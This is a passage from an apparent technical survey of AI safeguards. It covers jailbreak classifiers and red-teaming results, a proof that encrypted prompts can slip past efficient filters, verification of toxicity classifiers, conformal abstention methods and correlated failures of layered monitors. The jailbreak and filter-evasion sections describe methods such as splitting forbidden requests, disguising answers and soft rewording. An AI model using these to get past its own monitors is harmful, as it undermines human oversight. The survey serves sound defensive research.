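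An operator can make false blocks less harmful by using a milder response than refusal. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 launched with filters that passed certain risky requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Customers still got an answer, which made a very broad filter more tolerable. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that one outside tester saw these handovers on about 8 percent of general tasks, and another saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

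Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology filter and retrained the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) states that biology handovers fell by about 85 percent in testing. Retraining can reduce handovers without adding misses if the filter gets better at ranking requests, but Anthropic gives no figure for misses. It says only that the new filter still generally triggers on harmful and professional dual-use requests.

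### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed results for two generations of filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards. The filters mainly target content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff write a constitution, a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, and Claude generates requests and answers of each kind. Some of these are translated or rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. The filters are classifiers trained on the resulting examples.

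Anthropic's first generation of filters used one classifier for requests and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Of these, 86 percent succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4 percent succeeded with them. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7 percent.

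Further testing showed that attackers could evade the classifiers by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or by having the model disguise its answer. A classifier that reads only the answer may not recognise a code word defined in the request. These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of graduate-level science questions, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74 to 32 percent, and another lowered it to 49 percent.

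The 2026 successor, by Cunningham and colleagues, addresses this with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the request and answer together while the model is still writing. On its own, it took 50 percent more computation than the previous classifiers. To reduce this, the researchers put a classifier that needs less computation in front of it. This first classifier screens all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges, so a false alarm at this stage uses some extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal.

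In the final version, the first stage is a probe on Claude's activations. It passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final score for those exchanges is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores.

Each label in the probe's training data applies to a whole exchange, but a conversation that ends with forbidden instructions may begin like an ordinary chemistry lesson. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe could still learn to rate the opening as harmless. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, because otherwise a single token scoring +10 would trigger the filter. If the other 15 tokens score −4, the average is −3.1, which corresponds to a 4 percent probability of harm.

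The four systems they compared had these results:

| System | Added computing cost, first generation = 100 | Serious breaks found | Attempts by testers | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

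The final system used about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the first generation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1 percent to the compute needed to run the model.

The improvement in the refusal rate is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05 percent with 0.38 percent for the first generation, but the 0.38 percent was the statistically insignificant increase in refusals measured on the 5,000 conversations. Their own version of the first-generation system had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent, and both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

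### A measured rate and an absence of successful attacks

The 0.05 percent refusal rate was measured on a month of real traffic, a sample large enough to give a tight bound as long as later traffic is similar. The rate includes correct refusals as well as false ones, so false blocks can make up at most 0.05 percent of requests. It does not measure how many harmful requests got through.

The 4.4 percent was also measured, but on prompts that Anthropic generated. If those prompts were independent draws, the upper bound on the rate for further prompts from the same source would be about 4.8 percent. Attackers don't choose prompts at random, and will keep using whichever ones work.

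In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people try to break a system on purpose, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. A universal jailbreak is one method that gets detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Testers did find one serious break, which worked on more than five of the eight.

Similar results have not lasted. Anthropic's first prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by 183 people without a universal jailbreak. The company put an improved version online for a week in February 2025. It held for five days, and then four participants got past the filters on all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two-stage system from 2026 also withstood its official test, but experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

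The 198,000 attempts should not be treated as independent tests to compute a bound, because testers build on their earlier attempts and future attackers may use quite different methods. The ranking of the systems is also uncertain. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the first generation, and attempts were independent, a split of the 14 serious breaks at least this favourable to the final system would still occur about 15 percent of the time. The red-teaming does give a rough idea of the effort needed to break the final system, since its one serious break took 30 hours to find.

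### Models that no efficient prompt filter can protect

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no efficient prompt filter, however well trained, can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

Ball and colleagues' main theorem assumes that developers can train the filter by querying the model, but that the filter, once in use, lacks full access to the model's weights and must run much faster than the model. The researchers consider these limits realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model could replace it and would itself need to be aligned. The theorem also assumes that there are many innocent prompts and that the filter must accept most of them. The proof constructs a model and an attacker.

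1. A program that writes innocent prompts makes random choices. If "Please" and "Could you" are equally likely openings, a random bit can decide between them, and anyone who knows the program can recover the bit from the opening. A long prompt encodes many bits in this way.
2. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, which makes it look like random bits, and uses those bits to make the program's choices. The result is a prompt that looks just like an innocent one.
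3. The decryption key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a fairly long time even on many computers at once. The model has enough time to solve it, but the filter does not.
4. The model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The puzzle is to square a number t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time, where n is the product of two secret primes. Suppose the number is 2, t is 10 and n is 77. Squaring ten times gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on, ending at 16. The attacker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can replace the exponent 2¹⁰, or 1,024, with its remainder after division by 6 × 10, which is 4. They then only need to calculate 2⁴, which is 16. With very large primes and a large t, this shortcut saves a vast amount of work.

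The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and this construction assumes that repeated squaring has no shortcut for someone who doesn't know the primes. Two other theorems rule out every polynomial-time filter, even one more powerful than the model, when the model cooperates with the attacker. One assumes that the model and the attacker share a secret key, and that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The other gives the model a public key and assumes that public-key encryption exists.

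An output filter has more information because it can read both the prompt and the answer, but Ball and colleagues prove that it can still fail. For any model, there is another model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs, even if the filter runs longer than the model. This result also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and the harm depends on a message hidden in the text. It therefore applies to harms that are hard to recognise, such as a business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain clients. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their main theorem does not rule out an output filter that catches plainly harmful instructions, even if the prompt looked innocent.

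The theorems rule out a general method for making every untrusted model safe by adding a fast prompt filter, but they don't give an error rate for any filter now in use. They prove that certain models exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct may be contrived. A filter that misses 5 percent of a random sample of violations will still miss about 5 percent of similar violations.

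Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, and that filters outside the model cannot make it safe. The theorems support this if "safe" means secure against every possible prompt on every possible model. They don't rule out a filter that reduces the risk from a particular model to an acceptable level. They also don't rule out probes, which read the model's computation, although a probe isn't guaranteed to detect the decrypted request.

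Experiments on real models provide only weak evidence that the rate of harmful outputs stays above zero however many times a filter can query the model. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) gave several simple filters increasing numbers of queries. Harmful outputs became less frequent but levelled off above zero for every model and filter. However, the researchers identified harm by keywords, so some of the remaining outputs they counted as harmful may be harmless text that contains one of the keywords.

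### Verifying a filter mathematically

Testing covers only the texts someone has tried. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that a classifier blocks every point in a region of its internal space. They trained three toxicity classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier turns a text into a list of numbers x. Its last step computes a weighted sum w · x + b and converts it to a probability. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting points.

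Checking the box only requires finding the corner with the lowest score. At that corner, each coordinate is at its lower limit if its weight is positive and at its upper limit if its weight is negative. If the score there is above the threshold, so is every other score in the box.

Suppose there are two coordinates with weights 2 and −1, and b is 0. Two toxic texts at (1, 0) and (3, 4) each have a sum of 2, which gives a probability of 88 percent. The smallest box around them also contains the corner (1, 4), where the sum is −2 and the probability is 12 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, the classifier blocks both texts but does not block every point in the box.

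Every box failed, for all three classifiers and at both thresholds the researchers tried. A failing corner may not correspond to any text a person could write, and it can't be converted back into words. Kezins and colleagues respond that the failures reflect real mistakes, because some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes scored as low as 0.002. This is true, but a box drawn around a text the classifier misses is bound to fail, and scoring the 10,000 texts would have revealed the same mistakes without any boxes.

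A box that passed verification would give a limited guarantee, because Kezins and colleagues verify only the last step of the classifier, and new toxic texts can land outside the box. For the Llama classifier, a single box contained 23 percent of the toxic texts held back for testing.

They also modelled the toxic points as a mixture of bell curves and calculated the share of the mixture that lay above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the share was 90 percent for GPT-2, 80 percent for Llama and 55 percent for BERT. These shares describe the fitted curves and do not bound the miss rate for real texts. On 100 toxic test texts, the Llama classifier missed none and the GPT-2 classifier missed 15, although GPT-2 had the higher share.

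At a more cautious threshold, BERT's share rose to 100 percent, but it also blocked 59 of 100 harmless test texts. An operator who needs to know how often a filter will fail on customers' requests will still learn more from a labelled random sample of those requests.

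## When should a system delete claims or decline to answer?

Deleting only the doubtful claims in an answer keeps the rest, which would be lost if a filter blocked the whole answer because of one doubtful sentence. Deleting claims and declining to answer both require a confidence score and a threshold justified by calibration data.

### Deleting claims below a threshold

The standard method for deleting claims comes from *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024). Under this method, an answer fails if any false claim remains, and it bounds how often that happens.

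1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
2. The software scores every claim. The most useful score came from having the model answer the same question five more times and counting how many of the new answers support the claim.
3. For each calibration answer, a person checks every claim, and the software records the score of the highest-scoring false one. Deleting everything at or below that score would have removed every error.
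4. The software sorts the n recorded scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. For a new question, the software deletes every claim at or below the threshold, and a language model joins the remaining claims into prose.

With 25 calibration answers and α at 20 percent, the threshold is the 21st-lowest score. If the data are exchangeable, the next answer's score is equally likely to take any of 26 ranks, so it falls at or below the threshold with probability 21/26, or 81 percent. When it does, no false claim remains in the answer.

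One test question for GPT-4 was a request for a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy. The last column below shows what the method did at α = 20 percent. The counts are invented but consistent with a threshold of 2.

| Claim | New answers that support it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian journalist, author and lecturer | 5 | kept |
| Born on 30 July 1942 in Toronto | 1 | deleted |
| Best known as a senior writer for *The Globe and Mail* | 5 | kept |
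| Covered national and international news | 4 | kept |
| Wrote several books on Canadian politics and history | 4 | kept |
| Taught journalism at several universities | 3 | kept |
| Three-time nominee for the Governor General's Award | 0 | deleted |

Counting how many answers contain a claim works because a model that hasn't learned a person's birthday tends to produce a different date each time. But an error that the model repeats in every answer gets a high score, so the system keeps it.

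Mohri and Hashimoto hand-labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. About a quarter of the biographies were free of errors before any claims were deleted, and raising that to 80 percent meant deleting about half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points. On competition mathematics, deleting a tenth gave a similar gain. In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, and got the middle term wrong. The method deleted that step and the final result, leaving the reader one term to work out.

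The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, as in conformal risk control. With 25 calibration answers, the true success rate varies from one set to another with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points.

### When too little is left

The method deleted every claim about Luis Guillermo Rivera, a Colombian high jumper, and left the reader with a suggestion to use a search engine. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, object that this happens too often, because confidence scores are only weakly related to truth, so a strict threshold removes many true claims. When they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, they had to delete nearly the whole answer to get a 90 percent guarantee. Over several sets of medical questions, they kept an average of 24 percent of claims with the same guarantee.

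The first of their two remedies is a better score that combines four existing ones. Their software calibrates a threshold on one part of the training data, counts the claims kept on another part, and adjusts the weights of the four scores to keep more. With the combined score, the software kept 39 percent of claims under the 90 percent guarantee. The final calibration uses separate data, so the search for weights doesn't invalidate it.

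The second remedy lets the level of the guarantee vary between answers. The operator decides to keep at least 70 percent of the claims in most answers, and the software reports how likely each shortened answer is to be free of errors. The shingles answer keeps almost all its claims, with a 63 percent probability of being error-free. Across the medical questions, these probabilities ranged from about 50 to 85 percent and closely matched the observed rates. The method shows the trade-off between keeping claims and avoiding errors but doesn't improve it. A customer asking about a vaccine can't do much with a 63 percent probability, but the pharmacy's software could use it to send the question to a pharmacist.

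Cherian and colleagues also object that one threshold for all questions gives uneven protection. On biographies of people with rarely viewed Wikipedia pages, where the model is less accurate, the success rate fell well below the average that a single threshold guarantees. They address this with quantile regression, which can fit the level that 90 percent of the recorded scores fall below, rather than their average, and can let that level differ between groups of questions. The guarantee then holds within each group the operator defines in advance. No method can guarantee this for every individual question without deleting practically everything. In their test on 8,516 biographies, quantile regression kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

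These results should be treated with caution because the scores tracked the truth so poorly on biographies that the main tests allowed up to three false claims in each one, and because language models supplied the labels. On the medical questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo both wrote the answers and judged them against reference answers.

An operator could instead limit the share of false claims among those kept. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) does this for models that describe images. Its best score for a claim is the probability that the same model answers "Yes" when asked whether the claim is true. This score led to fewer empty answers than an external checker did. A stricter threshold can raise the share of false claims by deleting a true one, so the method uses Learn then Test. With 400 calibration images, correcting for up to 20,000 candidate thresholds loosened the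 10 percent limit to 17 percent. By the same formula, correcting for a fixed list of 20 thresholds would have loosened it to only 12.8 percent.

Neither version of the loss counts omissions. Suppose the assistant correctly writes that ibuprofen relieves back pain and that people on blood pressure tablets should ask a pharmacist first. If the second claim has a low score, the software deletes it, and the shortened answer counts as error-free even though it is more dangerous. A pharmacy that deletes claims should therefore have its judge label the shortened answer as a whole, and calibrate on those labels. Deleting a claim can then increase the loss, so this too needs Learn then Test.

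### Drawing a better answer instead

Deleting claims works better for biographies than for arguments, because a proof that is missing a step may be worthless. The language model that joins the remaining claims can also introduce new errors. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves answers whole and changes which ones the user can get.

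One system draws 20 answers to a question. A second model rates how likely each claim is to be right, given the claims before it. The system multiplies these ratings to score the answer, so an answer with five claims rated 0.9 each scores 0.59. It discards every answer that scores below a calibrated threshold and returns one of the others at random. This amounts to sampling from the model on condition that the answer's score meets the threshold.

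Some questions have no high-scoring answers, so abstention is always an option. Before the system discards any answers, abstention has 10 percent of the weight and each of the 20 answers has 4.5 percent. If eight answers pass, they have 36 percent of the original weight, and the system abstains with probability 10/46, or 22 percent. If only one passes, the probability is 69 percent, and if none does, the system always abstains.

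Calibration requires labels for all 20 answers to every calibration question. Raising the threshold can discard a correct answer while keeping a wrong one, so the failure rate for a question may go up. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore replace each question's failure rate with its highest failure rate at that threshold or any stricter one. This fix can have serious drawbacks in other settings but had few here. The resulting guarantee is again an average over calibration sets. It covers an answer chosen at random from 20 drawn answers, and holds only approximately if the operator samples differently.

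An experiment with Llama-3.3-70B compared the new method, which can abstain, with claim deletion on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. Both methods met their targets. On mathematics, deletion left many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60 percent error-free answers. The solutions that the new method returned became more complete as the target rose, because it abstained on hard problems and left its solutions to easy ones unchanged.

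On biographies, the answers that the new method returned were more complete and more helpful than shortened ones, but slightly less likely to be entirely true. When the comparison included abstentions, the judge, GPT-5.4, preferred deletion because it rated a heavily cut biography above a refusal. The comparison omitted deletion's step of rewriting the remaining claims, which may have made the shortened answers read worse than they had to.

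### Two error rates

Both methods count an abstention as a success. Suppose a system with an 80 percent success target receives 1,000 questions, declines 600 and gets 200 of the other 400 wrong. It meets its target because only 20 percent of all questions led to a wrong answer, even though half of the answers it gave were wrong.

An operator who wants to limit the total number of wrong answers can use the error rate over all questions. A stricter threshold for answering can remove wrong answers but not add them, so this rate never rises and conformal risk control applies directly. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs the error rate among answered questions, which is harder to control because a stricter threshold also shrinks the denominator. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong and a stricter threshold removes 20 correct ones, this rate rises from 10 to 12.5 percent.

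In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, Lin and Dong (2026) express a limit α on the error rate among answered questions as a limit on an average loss. A wrong answer has a loss of 1 − α, a correct answer −α, and an abstention 0. The average loss is at most zero exactly when the error rate is at most α. At α = 15 percent, about six correct answers offset one wrong answer.

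This loss still rises when the system declines a question it would have answered correctly, so the finite-sample guarantee of conformal risk control does not apply. Lin and Dong prove control only as the calibration set grows very large. With a 15 percent target and two small models, the average error rate among answered questions was 14.3 percent on questions about a passage and 13.8 percent on medical multiple-choice questions. The systems answered 46 and 59 percent of the questions, respectively, which was 6 to 7 percentage points more than with a Hoeffding bound, partly because the guarantee is weaker.

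An operator who wants a guarantee for a finite sample can use Learn then Test, but only the answered calibration questions count toward the bound. If the pharmacy's assistant answers 100 of its 300 calibration questions without an error and declines the rest, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its error rate among answered questions is 3.0 percent. If it had answered all 300 without an error, the bound would be 1.0 percent.

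### Selecting the trustworthy outputs in a batch

Some systems produce many outputs before anyone uses them. For example, a hospital might generate reports for a day's X-rays and want to know which ones doctors can use without a second reading. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) selects a subset of the outputs and keeps the false discovery rate, the average share of selected outputs that are bad, at or below α.

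The hospital trains a small model on labelled examples to predict whether a report will match a radiologist's. It then uses this model to score a separate calibration set. For each new report, it counts the calibration reports that did not match but scored at least as high, adds 1, and divides by the size of the calibration set plus 1. The result is a p-value for the hypothesis that the new report does not match.

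The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets the cut-off. Suppose the hospital has 999 calibration reports and 200 new ones, and 24 of the calibration reports are bad but score above some cut-off. That is about 25 in 1,000, so the hospital should expect about five such reports among the 200 new ones. If 50 new reports score above the cut-off, an estimated 10 percent of them are bad. The procedure picks the lowest cut-off at which this estimate is at most α, and the hospital sends every report that scores below the cut-off to a radiologist.

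The false discovery rate is the average, across batches, of the share of selected outputs that are bad, and a batch with nothing selected counts as zero. Suppose each day's reports form a batch, every report is bad, and the procedure selects a single report on one day in ten. The false discovery rate is then 10 percent, although every selected report is bad. An operator that selects only a few outputs at a time should therefore not read α as the chance that a given selected output is bad.

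Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions with two very old models. At a 5 percent limit, it selected about half of the correct answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat, which was wrong on roughly a quarter of the questions, and almost none from OPT-13B, which was wrong on about half. A simpler rule, which accepted any answer the model rated at least 95 percent likely to be right, exceeded the limit because the models were overconfident. A few hundred labelled examples were usually enough for the full method. This was also true for X-ray reports, though an automatic comparison of 14 findings decided whether a report was good.

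### The least a system must abstain

Abstention can lower the error rate among answered questions only by removing wrong answers, so the model's accuracy limits how many questions the system can answer. Kotte works out the minimum. Let μ be the error rate without abstention, and let p be the share of questions the system answers. Wrong answers that the system gives make up at most αp of all questions, if it meets the target. The questions it declines make up 1 − p, and at best the model would have got every one of them wrong. Therefore

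μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

and rearranging gives

share of questions declined = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

If a model gets 24 percent of questions wrong (μ = 0.24) and at most 10 percent of the answers it gives may be wrong (α = 0.10), the system must decline at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6 percent, of questions. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would get 760 right and 240 wrong. With a confidence score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the system could give all 760 right answers and 84 wrong ones, about 10 percent of 844, and decline the other 156. No statistical method can do better, however much calibration data it has. If the 10 percent limit applied to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those declined, the minimum would be μ − α, or 14 percent.

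The figures come from a 72-billion-parameter model that picks out names in news articles. The loss on that task is graded, so declining a partly wrong answer removes less error than declining a completely wrong one. If every imperfect answer had a loss of 0.5, an average loss of 0.24 would mean that 48 percent of answers were imperfect, and the minimum share of answers the system must decline would rise to 35 percent.

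Kotte compared the three bounds on 716 configurations, which came from six open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight datasets, up to six confidence scores and four targets from 5 to 20 percent. With δ at 10 percent, fixed-sequence testing certified only 51 configurations using Hoeffding, 72 using empirical Bernstein and 80 using betting, or 7 to 11 percent of the total. None of the certified configurations exceeded its target on the test data in the main run.

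The minimum abstention explains much of this low success rate. The table gives the average loss over the five smaller models and the minimum abstention for a 10 percent target. The last column shows roughly how often the best confidence score is higher for a good answer than for a bad one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | Average loss | Minimum abstention | Quality of best score |
|---|---|---|---|
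| Filling in JSON fields | 0.03 | 0% | 0.82 |
| Humanities exam questions | 0.33 | 26% | 0.67 |
| Names in news articles | 0.36 | 28% | 0.71 |
| Trivia questions | 0.44 | 38% | 0.82 |
| Names in noisy user-written text | 0.48 | 42% | 0.65 |
| Science exam questions | 0.52 | 46% | 0.60 |
| Names in finer categories | 0.54 | 49% | 0.72 |
| Questions typed into Google | 0.80 | 78% | 0.81 |

At the 10 percent target, hardly any configuration outside the JSON task got a certificate. With the target loosened to 40 percent, 28 percent of the configurations for names got one, along with 13 percent for question answering and 19 percent for exams. Larger models also helped, because they made fewer errors. In one family of models, the average loss fell from 49 percent with 3 billion parameters to 36 percent with 14 billion. The formula applies to any model, but all six models tested are far weaker than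 today's leading ones, so the number of certificates is weak evidence of what those could achieve.

### How good the score has to be

The minimum assumes a score that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. Suppose a system with an error rate of 24 percent has a score that only sorts questions into two groups. The 60 percent of questions with a high score have an error rate of 12 percent, and the 40 percent with a low score have an error rate of 42 percent. Declining all the low-scoring questions lowers the error rate to 12 percent, but the system cannot use this score to reach a 10 percent target, although the formula requires declining only 15.6 percent of questions.

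With a useless score, the same system would in effect decline questions at random. Declining 58 percent of them would reduce wrong answers from 24 to 10 percent of all questions, but the error rate among the questions it answered would still be 24 percent.

In Kotte's study, self-consistency, which measures how well several answers to the same question agree, was the best score on seven of the eight datasets. On the JSON task, the best score was the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely tokens. Combining scores improved the ranking in 23 of 34 cases, but it certified no configuration that a single score had not already certified. Cherian and colleagues gained much more from combining scores, but they measured how many claims survived at a fixed guarantee, and even a slightly better ranking directly increases that number. An operator who has already tried self-consistency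 will probably gain more from a better model than from combining scores.

### What to do with a rejected answer

When an answer scores low, a system can abstain, generate a new answer, or escalate the question to a person or another model. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that uses one score to choose between these options and sending the answer. The score is computed from only the text of the answers. The software turns several answers to a question into vectors of length 1 and measures how closely each vector lines up with the rest. If four of five answers have the same vector and the fifth is at right angles to them, each of the four scores 0.89 and the fifth scores 0.45. Like self-consistency, this method gives a high score to a mistake that the model makes every time.

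Pang and colleagues calibrate the gate with conformal risk control, which requires labels only for the calibration questions. Their guarantee limits the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, not the error rate among the answers sent. An operator who wants customers to be able to trust each answer therefore needs one of the stricter methods.

Generating a new answer after a rejection also weakens the guarantee if the operator calibrated the gate on single attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 60 percent chance of producing a correct answer that passes, a 5 percent chance of a wrong answer that passes, and a 35 percent chance of rejection. With up to three independent attempts, the chance of sending a wrong answer is 5 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35²), or 7.4 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because the gate mostly rejects answers to hard questions and each retry is on the same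 question. The chance of sending a wrong answer can then approach 15 percent, three times the single-attempt rate. The pharmacy should therefore calibrate the whole loop by running every calibration question through up to three attempts and labelling only what the customer would finally see.

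## What happens to error rates when several interventions are combined?

Retrying rejected answers is one way to combine interventions. A deployed assistant usually combines a prompt, an input filter, an output filter and a rule for abstaining, and it may also choose among several candidate answers. The system's error rate depends on whether these parts fail on the same cases and on how each part changes the next one's input.

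### Two filters in a row

Suppose the pharmacy runs every answer through two filters and blocks it if either one objects. Each filter misses 10 percent of violations. If their errors are independent, both miss 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. If they fail on exactly the same cases, both miss 10 percent, and the second filter adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that covers everything in between. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses,

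share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For the pharmacy, this is 1 percent plus ρ times 9 percent. A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7 percent, nearly four times the 1 percent rate for independent filters.

Two filters together produce fewer false blocks when they wrongly block the same answers. If each filter blocks 2 percent of acceptable answers, the pair blocks 2 percent when those answers are the same and 4 percent when none of them are. In the worst case, adding a second filter doubles the false blocks and catches no more violations. A fair test therefore compares the pair with a single filter at the same false-block rate.

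### Do filters miss the same cases?

Filters often miss the same requests, so combining them can reduce errors less than their separate error rates would suggest. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven filters on 647 harmful requests, each written in a blunt, a direct and an indirect version. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed the same requests more often than independent errors would predict. The hardest cases were 344 requests that the model, Gemma-4-31B, refused in the blunt version but answered in a softer one. The best single filter let through 153 of these while blocking 1 percent of harmless prompts. The best pair let through 108 but blocked 1.8 percent of harmless prompts, and the best single filter let through 116 at that same rate. When each combination was limited to blocking 1 percent of harmless prompts, no pair that blocked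 a request if either filter flagged it did better than the best single filter, and all seven filters together let through 184.

The model's own refusals are another layer of protection, but their failures overlap with those of the filters. Gemma answered 53 percent of the indirect requests, and the filter Qwen3Guard missed 60 percent of them. If these errors were independent, 32 percent of the requests would get past both, but by Karne's figures about 39 percent did. This is probably because both models treat explicit wording as a sign of harm, so gently worded requests get past both.

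Filters from different companies can still make correlated errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that vendors train on overlapping public text and often start from the same base models. It cites a study in which combining several models improved reliability by less than half as much as independence would predict. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models on a panel were wrong on 5.1 percent of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. An operator combining two filters should therefore run both on the same labelled violations and count how many both miss, rather than multiply their published miss rates.

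### Adding up certificates

Certificates can be false too, and the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, as in the Bonferroni correction. If the pharmacy has three certificates, each with δ at 5 percent, that chance is at most 15 percent. To be 95 percent confident in all three at once, the pharmacy can give each a δ of 1.67 percent. The bound from 300 clean tests then rises only from 1.0 to 1.4 percent.

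The permitted error rates also add up. If an answer is right only when three steps all succeed, and each step fails at most 10 percent of the time, the answer is wrong at most 30 percent of the time. If the failures were independent, the limit would be 27.1 percent. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) explains that the sum is a valid limit however the errors are related. It is too cautious when errors tend to occur together, which is common when the steps share inputs.

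These sums require every certificate to remain true once the parts are running together, and often one does not.

### How one part invalidates another's certificate

Suppose the pharmacy calibrated its output filter on answers written under an old system prompt. The filter misses 5 percent of plain dosing advice but 50 percent of advice that is only hinted at. A new prompt then removes most of the plain advice and none of the hints. With invented figures:

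| Per 10,000 answers | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain violations | 90 | 10 |
| Hinted violations | 10 | 10 |
| Violations that reach customers | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Filter's miss rate | 9.5% | 27.5% |

The system is now safer, but the filter misses more than 12 percent of violations, so a certificate that it misses at most 12 percent is now false. Multiplying the new violation rate by the filter's old miss rate would predict that 1.9 violations per 10,000 answers get past the filter, about a third of the actual number.

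Real filters also react to changes in style. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) rewrote model answers as stories without changing how harmful people judged them to be. One classifier's miss rate rose from 12 to 36 percent, while Llama Guard 3's fell slightly. The test used only 100 answers and models from 2024, but newer filters differ just as much in their sensitivity to style. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) put a sentence about an accredited university course in front of harmful answers, and 12.3 percent of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts flipped to "safe". The same sentence had almost no effect on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Additions that changed only the tone, such as a disclaimer, flipped about 2 percent of Llama Guard 4's verdicts.

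Changing the steering strength can have a similar effect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering toward various behaviours also changed how often models complied with harmful requests, typically by less than 15 percentage points. A filter applied after steering then receives a different mix of answers.

Probes are especially sensitive to changes in the model because they read its activations. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, although the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before.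 Rescoring stored harmless prompts and moving the threshold restored the rate without new labels, but this does not measure how many harmful prompts the probe misses.

Combining interventions can also create errors that none of them causes alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open model, and sent it 100 harmless prompts. When they tested the safeguards one at a time, the model refused 60 different prompts in total. If the safeguards had caused refusals independently at the same rates, 81 prompts would have been refused. The combined system refused 83, including 23 that were not refused in any of the individual tests. Two of the safeguards changed the text the model read. Together they caused refusals that neither caused alone, and they also altered the activations monitored by two other safeguards, both probes. Seven safeguards on a weak model is an extreme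 case, but it shows that an operator can't calculate a system's false-block rate from tests of its separate parts.

### Calibrate the whole, or split the budget?

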